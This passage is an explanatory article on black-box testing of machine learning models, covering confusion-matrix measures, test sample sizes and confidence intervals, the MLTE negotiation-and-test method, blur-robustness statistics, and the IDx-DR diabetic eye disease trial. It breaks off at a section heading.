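# Black-box testing of machine learning models for accuracy, runtime, robustness and explainability

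## What black-box testing checks, and how a requirement becomes a test

In black-box testing, the tester gives a program inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones, without looking inside the program. The same method works for a machine learning model, which is a program that a computer fits to examples instead of one that people write line by line. A white-box test, by contrast, uses knowledge of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its gradients (how strongly small changes affect the output) or its training data.

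Both terms come from ordinary software engineering, where a reviewer who has the source code can often find the faulty line by reading it. Giray (2020), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems*, explains that a learned model is produced by a training algorithm, which searches a large space of candidate programs for one that does well on a chosen measure, so nobody has written the rule that turns a given input into a given output. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, point out that two standard white-box practices, source code review and exhaustive coverage testing, do not apply to such models. Even a tester who has the complete model file may have to run the model to learn what it does.

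Testers often do not have the model file. Vendors treat weights and training data as trade secrets, and many customers, such as hospitals or banks, only rent access. They send inputs to the vendor's servers and receive little beyond the outputs. White-box access is still useful when available, because testers can use gradients to find the inputs most likely to break the model and check the training data for leaked test cases. Without gradients or training data, it is hard to learn much about why a model produced an output. But a black-box test needs only permission to run the model, and it can compare two products with completely different internals.

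### Two meanings of "testing"

Data scientists use the word "testing" for a step in building a model. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The developer divides the available data into three parts. The model learns from the training set, and the developer uses the validation set to choose settings that training does not fix, such as how fast the model learns. The developer then runs the model on the test set, which has not been used before, to get a final estimate of how it will perform on new data, such as 93% accuracy. Since all three parts usually come from the same dataset, this estimate holds for new data that resemble that dataset. The procedure does not determine whether 93% is good enough.

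Testing against a specification starts with a written requirement, which states what the model must do, under which conditions, and by what measure it passes. The test then ends in a pass or a fail. Maalej, Pham and Chazette (2023), in *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI*, observe that the people commissioning a classifier tend to agree that it should be as accurate as possible. That goal may suit a research competition, but a tester can't use it because no result could fail it. Maalej and colleagues want the parties to negotiate, for each use, which metrics matter and what values are acceptable.

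Accuracy requirements are hard to set because nobody knows before training how accurate a model the data will allow. A developer can promise that a payroll program will compute tax correctly, but not that a model will be 99% accurate. Vogelsang and Borg cite a survey that ranked requirements as the most difficult part of building machine learning systems, largely because this uncertainty disrupts the usual order of fixing the requirements, building, and inspecting at the end. As a compromise, Maalej and colleagues suggest using bands instead of exact values, like energy labels on refrigerators. The first release might have to reach Level 8 (80% to 89.9%) for precision, the share of the model's alarms that are right, and Level 9 (above 90%) for recall, the share of real cases that it catches. The second release would have to reach one level higher on each, with Level 10 starting above 98%.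 They leave open which levels are reasonable for which qualities. A model can still fail to reach a band, and a buyer who could not justify requiring 87% rather than 85% loses little by using one.

### Accuracy, runtime, robustness and explainability

A quality attribute is a testable property of a model. Four attributes recur across very different uses: accuracy, runtime, robustness and explainability. Some lists are longer, such as the quality model for machine learning components in a method from the US Army and Carnegie Mellon University.

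Accuracy is how often the model's output is right, most simply measured as the share of correct answers. Runtime is how long the model takes to answer. The average can hide a few very slow answers. If 98 queries take 50 milliseconds each and two take five seconds each, the average is about 150 milliseconds. Engineers therefore measure tail latency, for example the time within which 99 of 100 queries finish, which is five seconds in this case.

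Robustness is how well the model performs when its inputs are worse or stranger than usual, for example because of fog, a dirty lens, a typing error or a deliberate attempt to fool it. One measure is the accuracy the model loses when a tester degrades the inputs. A model that scores 92% on clear photographs and 81% on blurred copies loses 11 percentage points. Adel and colleagues recommend another approach, which is to test the model on a second dataset with different characteristics. Their example is a model trained on brain scans from people in one region of the world that then has to read scans from another.

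Explainability is whether a person can find out why a model gave the answer it did. One of the four data scientists Vogelsang and Borg interviewed divides it into explaining what the model has learned overall and explaining a single prediction. For single predictions, a tester can measure fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches what drove the output. If an explanation names income as the deciding factor in a refused loan, the tester changes only the income, checks whether the answer changes, and reports the share of cases in which it does. High fidelity does not guarantee that an explanation helps anyone. Adel and colleagues note that one clinician can accept an explanation that another rejects.

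Improving one quality of a model often makes another worse. A second interviewee, who builds credit models, constrains them so that the relation between inputs and outputs stays visible. This lowers their predictive power, but the customers usually still prefer them. If a requirement covers only one quality, the developer is free to meet it by making the others worse.

### Counting right and wrong answers

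"The share of right answers" is itself too crude for most purposes. Suppose an office pays insurance claims, and a model flags those that seem to contain an error so that a clerk can look before the money goes out. On 1,000 claims, of which 100 really contain an error, the results might be:

| | Claim has an error | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Model lets it through | 10 | 810 | 820 |
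| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Data scientists call such a table a confusion matrix. Its four inner cells hold the true positives (90 errors caught), the false positives (90 false alarms), the false negatives (10 errors missed) and the true negatives (810 correct claims let through). The common measures are ratios of these counts.

- Accuracy is all right answers over all claims: (90 + 810) / 1,000, or 90%.
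- Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of real errors that the model catches: 90 / 100, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of correct claims that it lets through: 810 / 900, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value, another name for precision, is the share of flagged claims that really contain an error: 90 / 180, or 50%.

Three of the four figures are 90%, but half of the clerks' work is wasted. Accuracy is the least informative figure. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees describes nearly the same case, in which 10% of the records contain errors and a program that always answers "no error" is 90% accurate. That program would be as accurate as the model in the table but would catch no errors.

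The weakness of positive predictive value is that it depends on how common errors are. Suppose a second office uses the same model, but only 10 claims in 1,000 contain an error. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the model catches 9 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so the positive predictive value drops to 9 / 108, about 8%. Clerks now open twelve claims to find one error. The interviewee with 20 years' experience says that most people do not understand this dependence, and he often reports lift instead, the factor by which the model beats a random choice. If 15% of a population belongs to the group a company is looking for and 60% of the people the model picks belong to it, the lift is 4. Lift can also mislead, because it is 5 in the first office and over 8 in the second, even though clerks in the second office open far more claims for each error they find.

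The choice of measure depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a missed error means a wrong payment of a few thousand euros and a false alarm takes a clerk five minutes, sensitivity should have the stricter limit.

### From a need to a verdict

The office needs to stop wrong payments without overloading the clerks, but no test can check that need as stated. The first step is to turn it into a requirement with operating conditions, which are the range of inputs and circumstances in which the model has to work. For this office, the model has to handle typed and scanned claims from every branch, in the mix of an ordinary month. The next step is to choose measures, which here would be sensitivity for the wrong payments and the number of flagged claims per day for the clerks' workload.

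Each measure needs a threshold that the model must meet. If the clerks can open 200 flagged claims a day, the limit on flagged claims is 200 a day. For minimum sensitivity, which is harder to set, Maalej and colleagues advise starting from the baseline, meaning the office's current performance, and from an analysis of which failures can occur, how often, with what consequences, and to whom they are acceptable. If the clerks working alone catch 80% of errors, a model that catches 75% is worse than the baseline. Suppose the office sets the minimum at 90%.

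Then the tester collects test data that match the operating conditions. These data should be sequestered, meaning that the developer never sees them, because a developer who has seen the test data can fit the model to them. The tester also needs a test oracle, which is whatever tells the tester whether an output is right. Here it might be two senior clerks who check every test claim against the paper file. Finally, the tester reaches a verdict by comparing the measurement with the threshold, allowing for chance. A mistake at any step can't be seen in the final number, but it makes the result invalid. For example, if the tester gathers only typed claims, the model can pass by a wide margin and still fail on scanned ones.

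Engineers separate two questions about such a test. Verification asks whether the system meets its specification, and validation asks whether it meets the user's need. The border is less firm than the definitions suggest. Adel and colleagues count a check of the accuracy level that a clinician asked for as validation, because the figure came from the user, and they count a check that the system produces its explanations in the specified way as verification. (The data scientist's "validation set" has nothing to do with either.)

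Maalej and colleagues describe a Google model that detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, with top accuracy in the laboratory. Its accuracy fell when it was deployed in Thai hospitals, because about 20% of the images taken there did not meet the quality assumed in training and evaluation. The system also fitted poorly into the hospitals' existing infrastructure, disrupted the nurses' work and made visits worse for patients. A specification that included poor images would have caught the accuracy problem, but the other problems could only have been found by watching people use the system.

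A requirement can easily omit the threshold, even when it is set in law. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but the full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives no figure for any of them. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so they initially choose the number themselves. Technical standards could supply the figures, since the Act presumes that a system conforming to a harmonised standard meets the corresponding requirement. But the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, on quality management. The German standards body DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness standard project on its page *AI trustworthiness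 framework*, and gives the same date for the accuracy standard. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned accuracy standard as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a numerical threshold for any one use. Partly because the standards are late, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

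### The oracle problem

In software engineering, the oracle problem is the difficulty of establishing the right output for a test input. For a program that adds up invoices, a calculator can serve as the oracle. Models are harder to check because people use machine learning mostly where nobody can write down the rule for the right answer, so testers can't check outputs against one.

Finding an oracle is easy for runtime, which a clock can measure. For accuracy, the oracle is usually a set of labels assigned by people, who make mistakes. If there are two possible answers and 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model will score 95% and fail a test with a 96% threshold. A model that is right 90% of the time will score about 86%, provided that its mistakes are unrelated to the labellers' (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86). The questions that Maalej and colleagues would settle before development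 starts include who labels the data and how much disagreement between labellers is acceptable. A tester can measure the disagreement by having two people label the same cases separately, and bring in a third person where they differ.

Sometimes the correct answer comes from later events, such as whether a borrower defaults on a loan. But that takes years, and the lender never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have defaulted.

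Robustness tests can reuse existing labels. A blurred photograph of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian, so the original label holds at least until the blur is so heavy that a person could not tell either. Metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs for two related inputs, can do without labels altogether. Explainability is the hardest property to test because nobody has a list of the true reasons for a model's outputs to check an explanation against. Asking users whether they like an explanation does not measure whether it is correct.

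### How many tests a verdict needs

A model's test score depends partly on which cases happen to be in the test set. Suppose the requirement is 90% accuracy and the model gets 180 of 200 test claims right. That is exactly 90%, but on another 200 claims it might have got 175 or 186 right. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For 180 out of 200, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives about 85% to 93%. The result is compatible with a true accuracy of 86%, so it does not establish that the model meets the requirement.

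With 1,800 correct out of 2,000, the interval narrows to about 89% to 91%. Ten times as many tests make it roughly a third as wide, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of tests. This still does not establish 90% accuracy, since the lower end is below 90%. To raise the lower end to 90%, the model would need 189 correct out of 200, or 1,827 out of 2,000, which a model that is only just accurate enough will seldom achieve.

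The requirement therefore has to state whether the score itself or the lower end of the interval must reach the threshold. If a score of 90% on 200 tests is enough, the buyer bears the risk, because a model with a true accuracy of 88% will pass more than one time in five. If the lower end must reach 90%, the developer bears the risk, and must either deliver a model with an accuracy well above 90% or pay for a much larger test.

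The uncertainty in a result also depends on the number of relevant cases, not the size of the whole test. The 1,000 claims in the table contained only 100 errors, and sensitivity is calculated from those 100. If 90 are caught, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. The measured sensitivity matches the 90% the office wanted, but the model does not pass on the stricter reading because the interval extends below 90%.

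For rare failures testers often use a simpler plan: run many tests and accept the model only if none fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that failures are below 1%, the tester wants that chance to be at most 5% for a model that fails 1% of the time:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

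Rounded up, that is 299 tests without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the number to 473. For a limit of 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 tests without a failure. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed without a failure is three divided by the failure rate to be excluded. Showing that failures stay below one in a million would therefore take about three million tests, each with an oracle to judge it, which is more than most testers can run.

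The 5% also applies to each attempt separately. If a developer submits fourteen versions that each fail 1% of the time, and each is tested on 299 new inputs, the odds are about even that at least one passes, so a tester should count attempts as well as failures. Reusing the old inputs is worse, because the developer can fix the cases that failed and leave other faults in place.

These figures hold only if the tests are independent and the tester draws inputs from the same distribution that the model will meet in use. Three hundred frames from one minute of video amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests, since a model that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. The second assumption failed in the Thai hospitals. Suppose the model had scored 90% on a test there that included only good images, but a fifth of the real images were poor. Its accuracy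 over all patients could then be anywhere from 72%, if it got every poor image wrong, to 92%, if it got every one right. Testing another ten thousand good images would not narrow that range.

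## The Army and Carnegie Mellon method for turning system needs into model tests

MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, pronounced "melt") is a procedure for agreeing on what a model must do and then testing whether it does. It comes with a free Python package that stores the requirements, runs the tests and produces a report. The procedure addresses failures like the one in the Thai hospitals, where the conditions of use differed from what the developers had assumed.

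### How the project began

In *Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE)*, a post on the personal blog Undecidable, Kyle Dotterrer recalls starting the MLTE project with fellow students at Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues at the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. They wanted to bring some of the discipline of ordinary software engineering to machine learning. A team at the university's Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research centre, now develops MLTE.

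*MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) described the first version of the method and the problems it was meant to solve. Data scientists and software engineers often work in separate teams, or the organisation buys the model from an outside firm, so a requirement that one side takes for granted may never reach the other. Data scientists may then deliver a model that is accurate enough but too slow for the product. Even when the teams agree on requirements, the usual documentation covers the model and its data but not the requirements, and testing tools don't link their measurements to any requirement.

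Grace Lewis, who leads the work at the Software Engineering Institute, had earlier studied such mismatches in defence, government and industry. In *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models*, Lewis (2024) told a defence conference that a lack of test cases and test data was one of their largest sources. Model developers complained that they had no requirements to test against and no test data resembling real use. The software engineers who had to integrate the finished model into a larger system complained that they did not know how to test it.

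Many organisations have the same trouble. In *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 studies covering 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses. In 19 of the studies, practitioners found testing hard because they had no specification. They knew that no model is always right, but could not define how many mistakes, or which kinds, were acceptable. They found accuracy thresholds particularly difficult to set. In 17 studies, practitioners described unrealistic expectations, such as customers demanding no false positives at all. Some practitioners had no way to test robustness, while others had several measures but no agreement on which to use.

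These figures count the studies that reported each problem, so 19 out of 50 does not mean that 38% of practitioners struggle with specifications. (Lewis and Christian Kästner co-wrote both the review and the first MLTE paper.) The review documents the difficulty of setting thresholds but does not offer a solution. MLTE doesn't supply the thresholds either, but it gives the people concerned an occasion to debate them and a place to record them.

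### From negotiation to report

The 2023 workflow had two negotiations, each followed by a round of testing. The first covered accuracy, and the second covered everything else, such as robustness and running costs. In the current documentation, for version 2.6.0, negotiation continues throughout development and resumes whenever a test fails or a requirement turns out to be unrealistic. (The MLTE package itself has since reached version 2.7.0.)

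In a meeting, a facilitator takes the system's owners, software engineers, data scientists and anyone else involved in the project through a form called the negotiation card. They record the system's goals, with a metric and a baseline for each. They also describe the data, the computer on which the model will run, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the risks of false positives and false negatives. MLTE's guide to the card gives the example of a model that finds recordings of a particular person's voice. A false positive makes an analyst spend time listening to the recording, while a false negative may hide information crucial to an investigation.

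A fully completed card can still contain poor entries. The guide's sample metric for this system is accuracy above 90%, against a human baseline of about 60%. As with the insurance claims, accuracy is a poor choice because a model that never flags anything also exceeds 90% if fewer than one recording in ten belongs to the person. The sample entry for labelling is also weak because it has a single expert labelling all the data, so the team could not measure how often two experts would disagree.

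After training a model, the developers run a few tests and compare the results with the baseline. If the model falls short, they first check whether the card needs to change, then retrain the model and test again. Some changes to the card are justified, but this step also lets a team lower a threshold simply because the model missed it. The documentation is also inconsistent about when this first round ends. It ends when the model beats the baseline according to the process page, but when the model exceeds the team's specified thresholds according to MLTE's user guide. A voice model with 70% accuracy would meet the first rule but not the second.

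In the second round, developers test all the other requirements. In the 2023 version, they wrote a specification, a list of properties grouped under functionality, robustness and costs. They now write a test suite. Each test case has a name, a goal, a link to a requirement on the card, a threshold and a measurement, which developers can add later. In the user guide's example, a model passes the accuracy test if it scores at least 0.98. MLTE has built-in measurements for processor use, memory, file size and graphics cards, and developers can write their own functions for anything else.

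The package stores the evidence that each measurement produces. Validation then compares this evidence with the threshold. The source code in MLTE's *validator* shows that the test author supplies a yes/no condition, and the software records a success if it is true and a failure if it is false. If the author supplies only a message, the software records information without a verdict. MLTE's *Creating a new Demo* has a separate step for checks that need human judgement.

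Finally, the package combines the results with entries from the card in a report, so that readers can see each result alongside what the parties agreed. If the stakeholders decide the results are unsatisfactory, negotiation starts again. Developers can add their test code to a catalogue, where other teams in the organisation can find and reuse it.

### The six parts of a scenario

In *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*, Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024) give "the system shall be secure" as an example of a typical vague requirement. It becomes more useful with the added detail that, in normal operation, the system grants access only to registered users, because a tester can then try to get in without registering. Software architects have long written requirements like this as quality attribute scenarios, which have six parts. The table applies these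 parts to another requirement for the voice system, a limit on response time.

| Part of the scenario | What it states | Voice example | What it becomes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | What arrives | An audio recording | The test data |
| Source of stimulus | Where it comes from | The analyst's application | The source of the test data |
| Environment | Under what circumstances | Normal operations | The context that the tester reproduces |
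| Artifact | What receives it | The model | Always the model under test |
| Response | What happens | The model processes the recording | The measurement |
| Response measure | How to judge the response | At most 5 seconds | The condition for passing |

The stimulus, its source and the environment make up the operating conditions, and the response measure contains the threshold. Separate fields make gaps easy to see. A team that writes "a photograph" as the stimulus must then say who took it and with what device, and may remember that some users have old phones.

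The scenario has no field for the test oracle or the number of tests. Brower-Sinning and colleagues leave the amount of data to be decided when the developer turns the scenario into test code, and they expect that the developer may also have to supply the statistical test. Even a complete scenario can be ambiguous. "At most 5 seconds" could apply to every recording, to the average or to 99 in 100 recordings, and the example does not give the length of the recordings.

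### A flower identifier for a botanical garden

Brower-Sinning and colleagues work through the method with an imaginary app that names the flowers visitors photograph in a botanical garden. Some visitors use their own phones and others borrow cheap devices from the garden. The five requirements are:

| Quality | Requirement | Test data | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The model works equally well everywhere in the garden | Photographs from each section, in proportion to the flowers there | At least 90% correct in every section |
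| Robustness to blur | Slightly blurred photographs do not lower accuracy | Three sets: minimal blur, maximum blur and one in between | Same rate as for sharp photographs, judged by a significance test at p = 0.05 |
| Robustness to a lost colour channel | A missing red, green or blue channel does not lower accuracy | Three sets, each lacking one channel | Same rate as for full photographs, judged in the same way |
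| Performance on the device | The model runs on the loaned devices without exhausting their resources | The ordinary test set | At most 30% of the processor, 512 MB of memory and 128 GB of disk |
| Interpretability | The app shows visitors which parts of the picture mattered | The ordinary test set | A heat map with every answer |

A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would probably never have tested for a missing colour channel. The requirement exists because someone at the negotiation knew that the garden's loaned devices sometimes lose one. This is the best argument for the method, because skill in data science would not have revealed this hardware fault.

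The fairness requirement prevents a good result in the rose garden from hiding a bad one among the succulents, but testing it takes more photographs than testing overall accuracy. Suppose the garden has five sections, the tester has 100 photographs from each, and the model's true accuracy is 92% everywhere. The model has about an 82% chance of getting at least 90% right in any one section, but only about a 38% chance of doing so in all five. With 1,000 photographs per section, the chance of passing in all five rises to about 95%.

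Testers can easily measure the device limits with standard system tools if they run the model on the loaned device and not on a developer's workstation. The stated purpose of the 30% limit is a reasonable response time, but processor use is a poor measure of that, because a model could use 20% of the processor and still keep a visitor waiting for a minute. The memory limit is too generous, because 512 MB is all the memory the device has, and the operating system and the rest of the app need some of it. A model that used 500 MB would pass the test but could crash the device.

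The developers must produce the heat map with Integrated Gradients, a method that scores each pixel by its contribution to the answer. The method needs access to the model's gradients, but a tester can confirm from the output alone that there is a heat map. This test doesn't check whether the heat map explains anything.

### Why a small test makes the blur requirement easier to pass

Two sets of photographs will seldom give exactly the same score, even if blur does no harm. To allow for chance, Brower-Sinning and colleagues specify a Wilcoxon rank-sum test. According to Togaware's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum Test*, this test starts by assuming that both sets of results have the same distribution. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption holds. When p is below 0.05, statisticians conventionally reject the assumption and call the difference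 significant.

The published requirement does not state which outcome is a pass, and MLTE would accept either, since whoever writes the test sets the condition. The more plausible rule is that a model passes if the test finds no significant difference, because passing models when p is below 0.05 would pass only those whose accuracy changes with blur. Deepchecks, another testing library, has a rule of this form for a different purpose. Its *DominantFrequencyChange.add_condition_p_value_greater_than* passes a dataset if the p-value for a change in how often values occur is above a chosen minimum.

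Suppose the flower model, tested this way, classifies 90 of 100 sharp photographs correctly but only 82 of 100 blurred ones. The p-value is about 0.10, so the model passes. If it classifies 900 of 1,000 sharp photographs and 820 of 1,000 blurred ones correctly, the loss is again eight percentage points, but the p-value is less than one in a million and the model fails. With only 20 photographs of each kind, a model could pass even if its accuracy dropped from 90% on sharp photographs (18 correct) to 65% on blurred ones (13 correct).

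This rule wrongly treats a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence that there is none. A p-value of 0.10 means only that chance could fairly easily produce such a gap. A developer can therefore make passing more likely by collecting fewer photographs. Conversely, a very large test can fail a model over a trivial difference. With 10,000 photographs of each kind, a model that scores 90% on sharp ones and 89% on blurred ones fails (p about 0.02), although few visitors would notice the difference.

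The choice of test is also questionable. The rank-sum test is for two independent samples, as the statistics tutorial *Independent samples (The Mann–Whitney U/Wilcoxon Rank Sum)* points out. If the tester makes the blurred photographs by copying the sharp ones, every photograph has a partner, and a paired test such as McNemar's is more suitable. McNemar's test uses only the photographs whose answers blur changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If eight answers changed from right to wrong and none changed back, the totals are still 90 and 82, but the p-value drops to about 0.008. If 13 got worse and five got better, it stays at about 0.10. A paired test can therefore detect more damage with the same photographs, but it would not fix the underlying problem, because with few enough photographs it would still detect no damage.

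### Setting a non-inferiority margin

A better rule uses a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of accuracy the garden will accept. The parties fix this margin before the test, and the model passes only if its loss is smaller than the margin, even after allowing for chance. Drug researchers use such margins to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one.

Let *s* be the share of sharp photographs that the model gets right, *b* the share of blurred ones, *n* the number of photographs of each kind and *m* the margin. For two independent sets, the model passes if

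(*s* − *b*) + 1.96 × √[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*] < *m*

The left side is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the loss. With a margin of five percentage points, the two rules give these verdicts:

| Sharp photographs right | Blurred photographs right | 95% interval for the loss, in points | "No significant difference" | Five-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 82 of 100 | −1.6 to 17.6 | Pass | Fail |
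| 900 of 1,000 | 820 of 1,000 | 5.0 to 11.0 | Fail | Fail |
| 90 of 100 | 89 of 100 | −7.5 to 9.5 | Pass | Fail |
| 900 of 1,000 | 890 of 1,000 | −1.7 to 3.7 | Pass | Pass |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 8,900 of 10,000 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Fail | Pass |

The model that loses eight points now fails at both sizes. The model that loses one point passes with 1,000 or more photographs but fails with 100, because the true loss could then be as high as 9.5 points. This gives a developer with a good model a reason to collect more data.

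This approach requires a larger test. For an 80% chance of passing with a five-point margin, a model that is right 90% of the time and unaffected by blur needs about 565 sharp photographs and 565 blurred ones. With a two-point margin, it needs about 3,500 of each, because the number grows with the inverse square of the margin. Using sharp and blurred copies of the same photographs, with a formula suited to pairs, would usually reduce these numbers.

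The people who run the garden should choose the margin, because statistics cannot determine how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. The developer should explain how many photographs each choice would require. A margin of five points means that one more visitor in twenty could get the wrong name for a flower, which is probably tolerable in a garden but would not be if the app told people which berries were safe to eat. The margin limits only the loss, so a model that got 60% of sharp photographs and 59% of blurred ones right could pass. The requirement therefore also needs a minimum accuracy, like the 90% in the fairness requirement. MLTE needs no changes for any of this, since a developer can write the inequality as the condition for passing.

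### Which qualities belong to the model

A team filling in the card must also decide which qualities to consider. International standards, including ISO 25059 for AI systems, list qualities, but *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) criticizes ISO 25059 for mixing qualities of a model with qualities of the whole system. One of its entries is co-existence, a product's ability to share a computer with other products without disturbing them. A model's developer can't test that alone, because the result depends on the other products. But the developer can test whether the model stays within a memory limit that the system's designers set to make co-existence possible.

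To separate the two levels, Lewis and colleagues collected 163 quality attributes from three standards and two earlier studies, one of them from the travel company Booking.com, and merged duplicates to leave 80 groups. They defined a component as the model together with the code that prepares its inputs and, where necessary, converts its outputs. Four team members, two from software engineering and two from data science, separately judged each group. They asked whether a tester could check the quality on the component, whether it belonged to the system but placed requirements on the component, and whether a tester could check it only on the system. Their first judgements agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussion they marked 44 groups as testable on the component, and further merging and sorting reduced these to 30 attributes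 in seven categories.

The categories are behaviour analysis, confidence, consistency, continued operation, maintenance and evolution, responsible AI, and security and privacy. Accuracy (called functional correctness) and explainability come under confidence. Robustness and time behaviour come under continued operation. The team left out scalability because they regarded it as a property of the system that depends largely on the servers running the model, though several respondents to their later survey thought it should have been included. Some qualities classed as "testable on the component" cannot be tested from outside. Understandability, for instance, is how easily people can follow the component's code and design, which nobody can judge from its outputs.

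Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 practitioners in August and September 2025. The practitioners gave 128 answers to an open question about which properties they test. About 19% of the answers were accuracy and related measures, and the next most common, including latency and bias, made up about 6% each. The practitioners then rated the 30 attributes for importance and difficulty of testing. They placed functional correctness and robustness among the five most important. Explainability was among the five least important and the five hardest to test, and time behaviour was among the five easiest to test.

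The low rating for explainability may reflect the difficulty of testing it, or the kind of work these respondents do. Nahar and colleagues found that the need for explainability keeps practitioners in regulated fields from using deep learning. The survey had 22 respondents, invited from a government technology centre, a research institute and one large company, so it cannot show how important explainability is elsewhere.

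The wording of the questions also weakens the results. The open question included the words "do you (or should you) usually test", so the answers mix what respondents test with what they think they should test. At the end, all 22 respondents agreed that considering quality attributes leads to the early detection of more problems. But the statement invited agreement, and more than half of the respondents were unfamiliar with quality attributes or had only read about them.

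### Developers test their own models

In MLTE, the owners and users of the system contribute their knowledge of the task and the conditions in which the model will work. Software engineers identify the limits that the rest of the system imposes. The developers explain what is feasible, write the test cases, choose or make the test data, run the tests and validate the results. The stakeholders then read the report and accept the model or reopen the negotiation.

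This division is efficient because developers can test every new version within minutes and find problems while they are easy to fix. It also lets them control most of what determines the verdict. They can choose how many photographs to blur and how much to blur them, and the procedure does not require sequestered data. Two of the five flower requirements use a test set that the developers set aside from their own data. This matters even when developers are honest, because someone who has worked on a model for months will tend to think of the inputs it was built to handle.

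The stored evidence offers some protection because stakeholders can inspect the code, data and results, and can repeat or extend the tests. Lewis wants government testers to do this with contractors' evidence and use the results to plan and reduce later field testing. That would save time, but if the government dropped a field test because a contractor's model had passed a weak blur test, the weakness would go undetected until someone used the model.

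The evidence that MLTE improves models is mostly what its users have told its developers. Maffey and colleagues had not yet evaluated it in 2023. A year later, Brower-Sinning and colleagues described an organisation whose models had often failed during integration, testing and operation. Several of its teams had adopted MLTE, and developers and product owners there said that it made data scientists think beyond accuracy, uncovered more requirements and caught failures before the models went into use. The paper does not report how many people said this, or how many failures occurred before and after adoption. Lewis reported, also without figures, "very positive feedback and results" from the Army's centre, which helped to develop the method.

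Lewis proposed measuring the time between the government's decision that a system is ready and the day it passes all its field tests. If MLTE works, that time should be shorter for projects that use it than for similar projects without it. The 2026 paper does not include this comparison, and Lewis and colleagues still list as future work a larger evaluation of the quality model and a study of how people use it within MLTE.

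## Accuracy thresholds in the clinical trial of an AI for diabetic eye disease

Under MLTE, developers control most of what determines the verdict. The company IDx gave up much of that control in 2017 when it tested IDx-DR, an AI that detects diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. It was the first AI in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore.

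### Separate limits for missed disease and false alarms

Diabetic retinopathy is the main cause of blindness and vision loss among working-age Americans, and more than 24,000 people in the US lose vision to it each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye exams as often as doctors recommend. IDx wanted to put a camera in the primary-care office, where these patients already go, and use software to determine who needs to see an eye specialist.

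The software reports whether a patient has "more than mild" retinopathy, the stage at which US ophthalmologists stop relying on a yearly check and consider treatment. The main risk, according to the FDA's decision summary on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, is that the software misses a case and a patient who needs care goes home. The FDA expects later screenings to catch some of these cases, because the disease progresses slowly. It sees little harm in a false alarm that sends a patient to a specialist, since people with diabetes should see one every year anyway.

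A single accuracy threshold would have hidden this difference, as it would have for the insurance claims. IDx and the FDA therefore agreed on two thresholds before the trial, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Abràmoff and colleagues say only that these figures reflect "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements". So the thresholds depended partly on how many patients the company expected to recruit, and neither document derives them from the harm caused by a missed case.

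### A locked system and untrained operators

Ten primary-care practices across the United States enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. IDx paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its endpoints, statistics and design. Before the first patient arrived, an outside firm locked the software, including the cut-off between a positive and a negative result. The same firm held the images and results in escrow and did all the maintenance, so IDx could neither adjust the system nor see how well it was performing. Another contractor managed the data and audited the sites.

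The operators were employees of the practices who had never photographed an eye. After a four-hour course, they took two pictures of each eye. The software checked the quality within seconds and prompted the operator to retake the pictures if it was too low. After three failed attempts, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried up to three more times. These conditions were much closer to ordinary use than a test on good photographs from an eye clinic would have been.

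Partway through the trial, the statistician, who could not see any results, switched recruitment towards patients with high blood sugar to get enough people with the disease to measure sensitivity. IDx also tested the system's consistency in a separate study, in which 24 patients each went through the whole procedure ten times, with three operators and two cameras of the same model. After five unreadable sets of pictures were excluded, the system's answer never changed for 23 patients and changed once for the other.

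### Why a reading centre is a better oracle than the doctor on site

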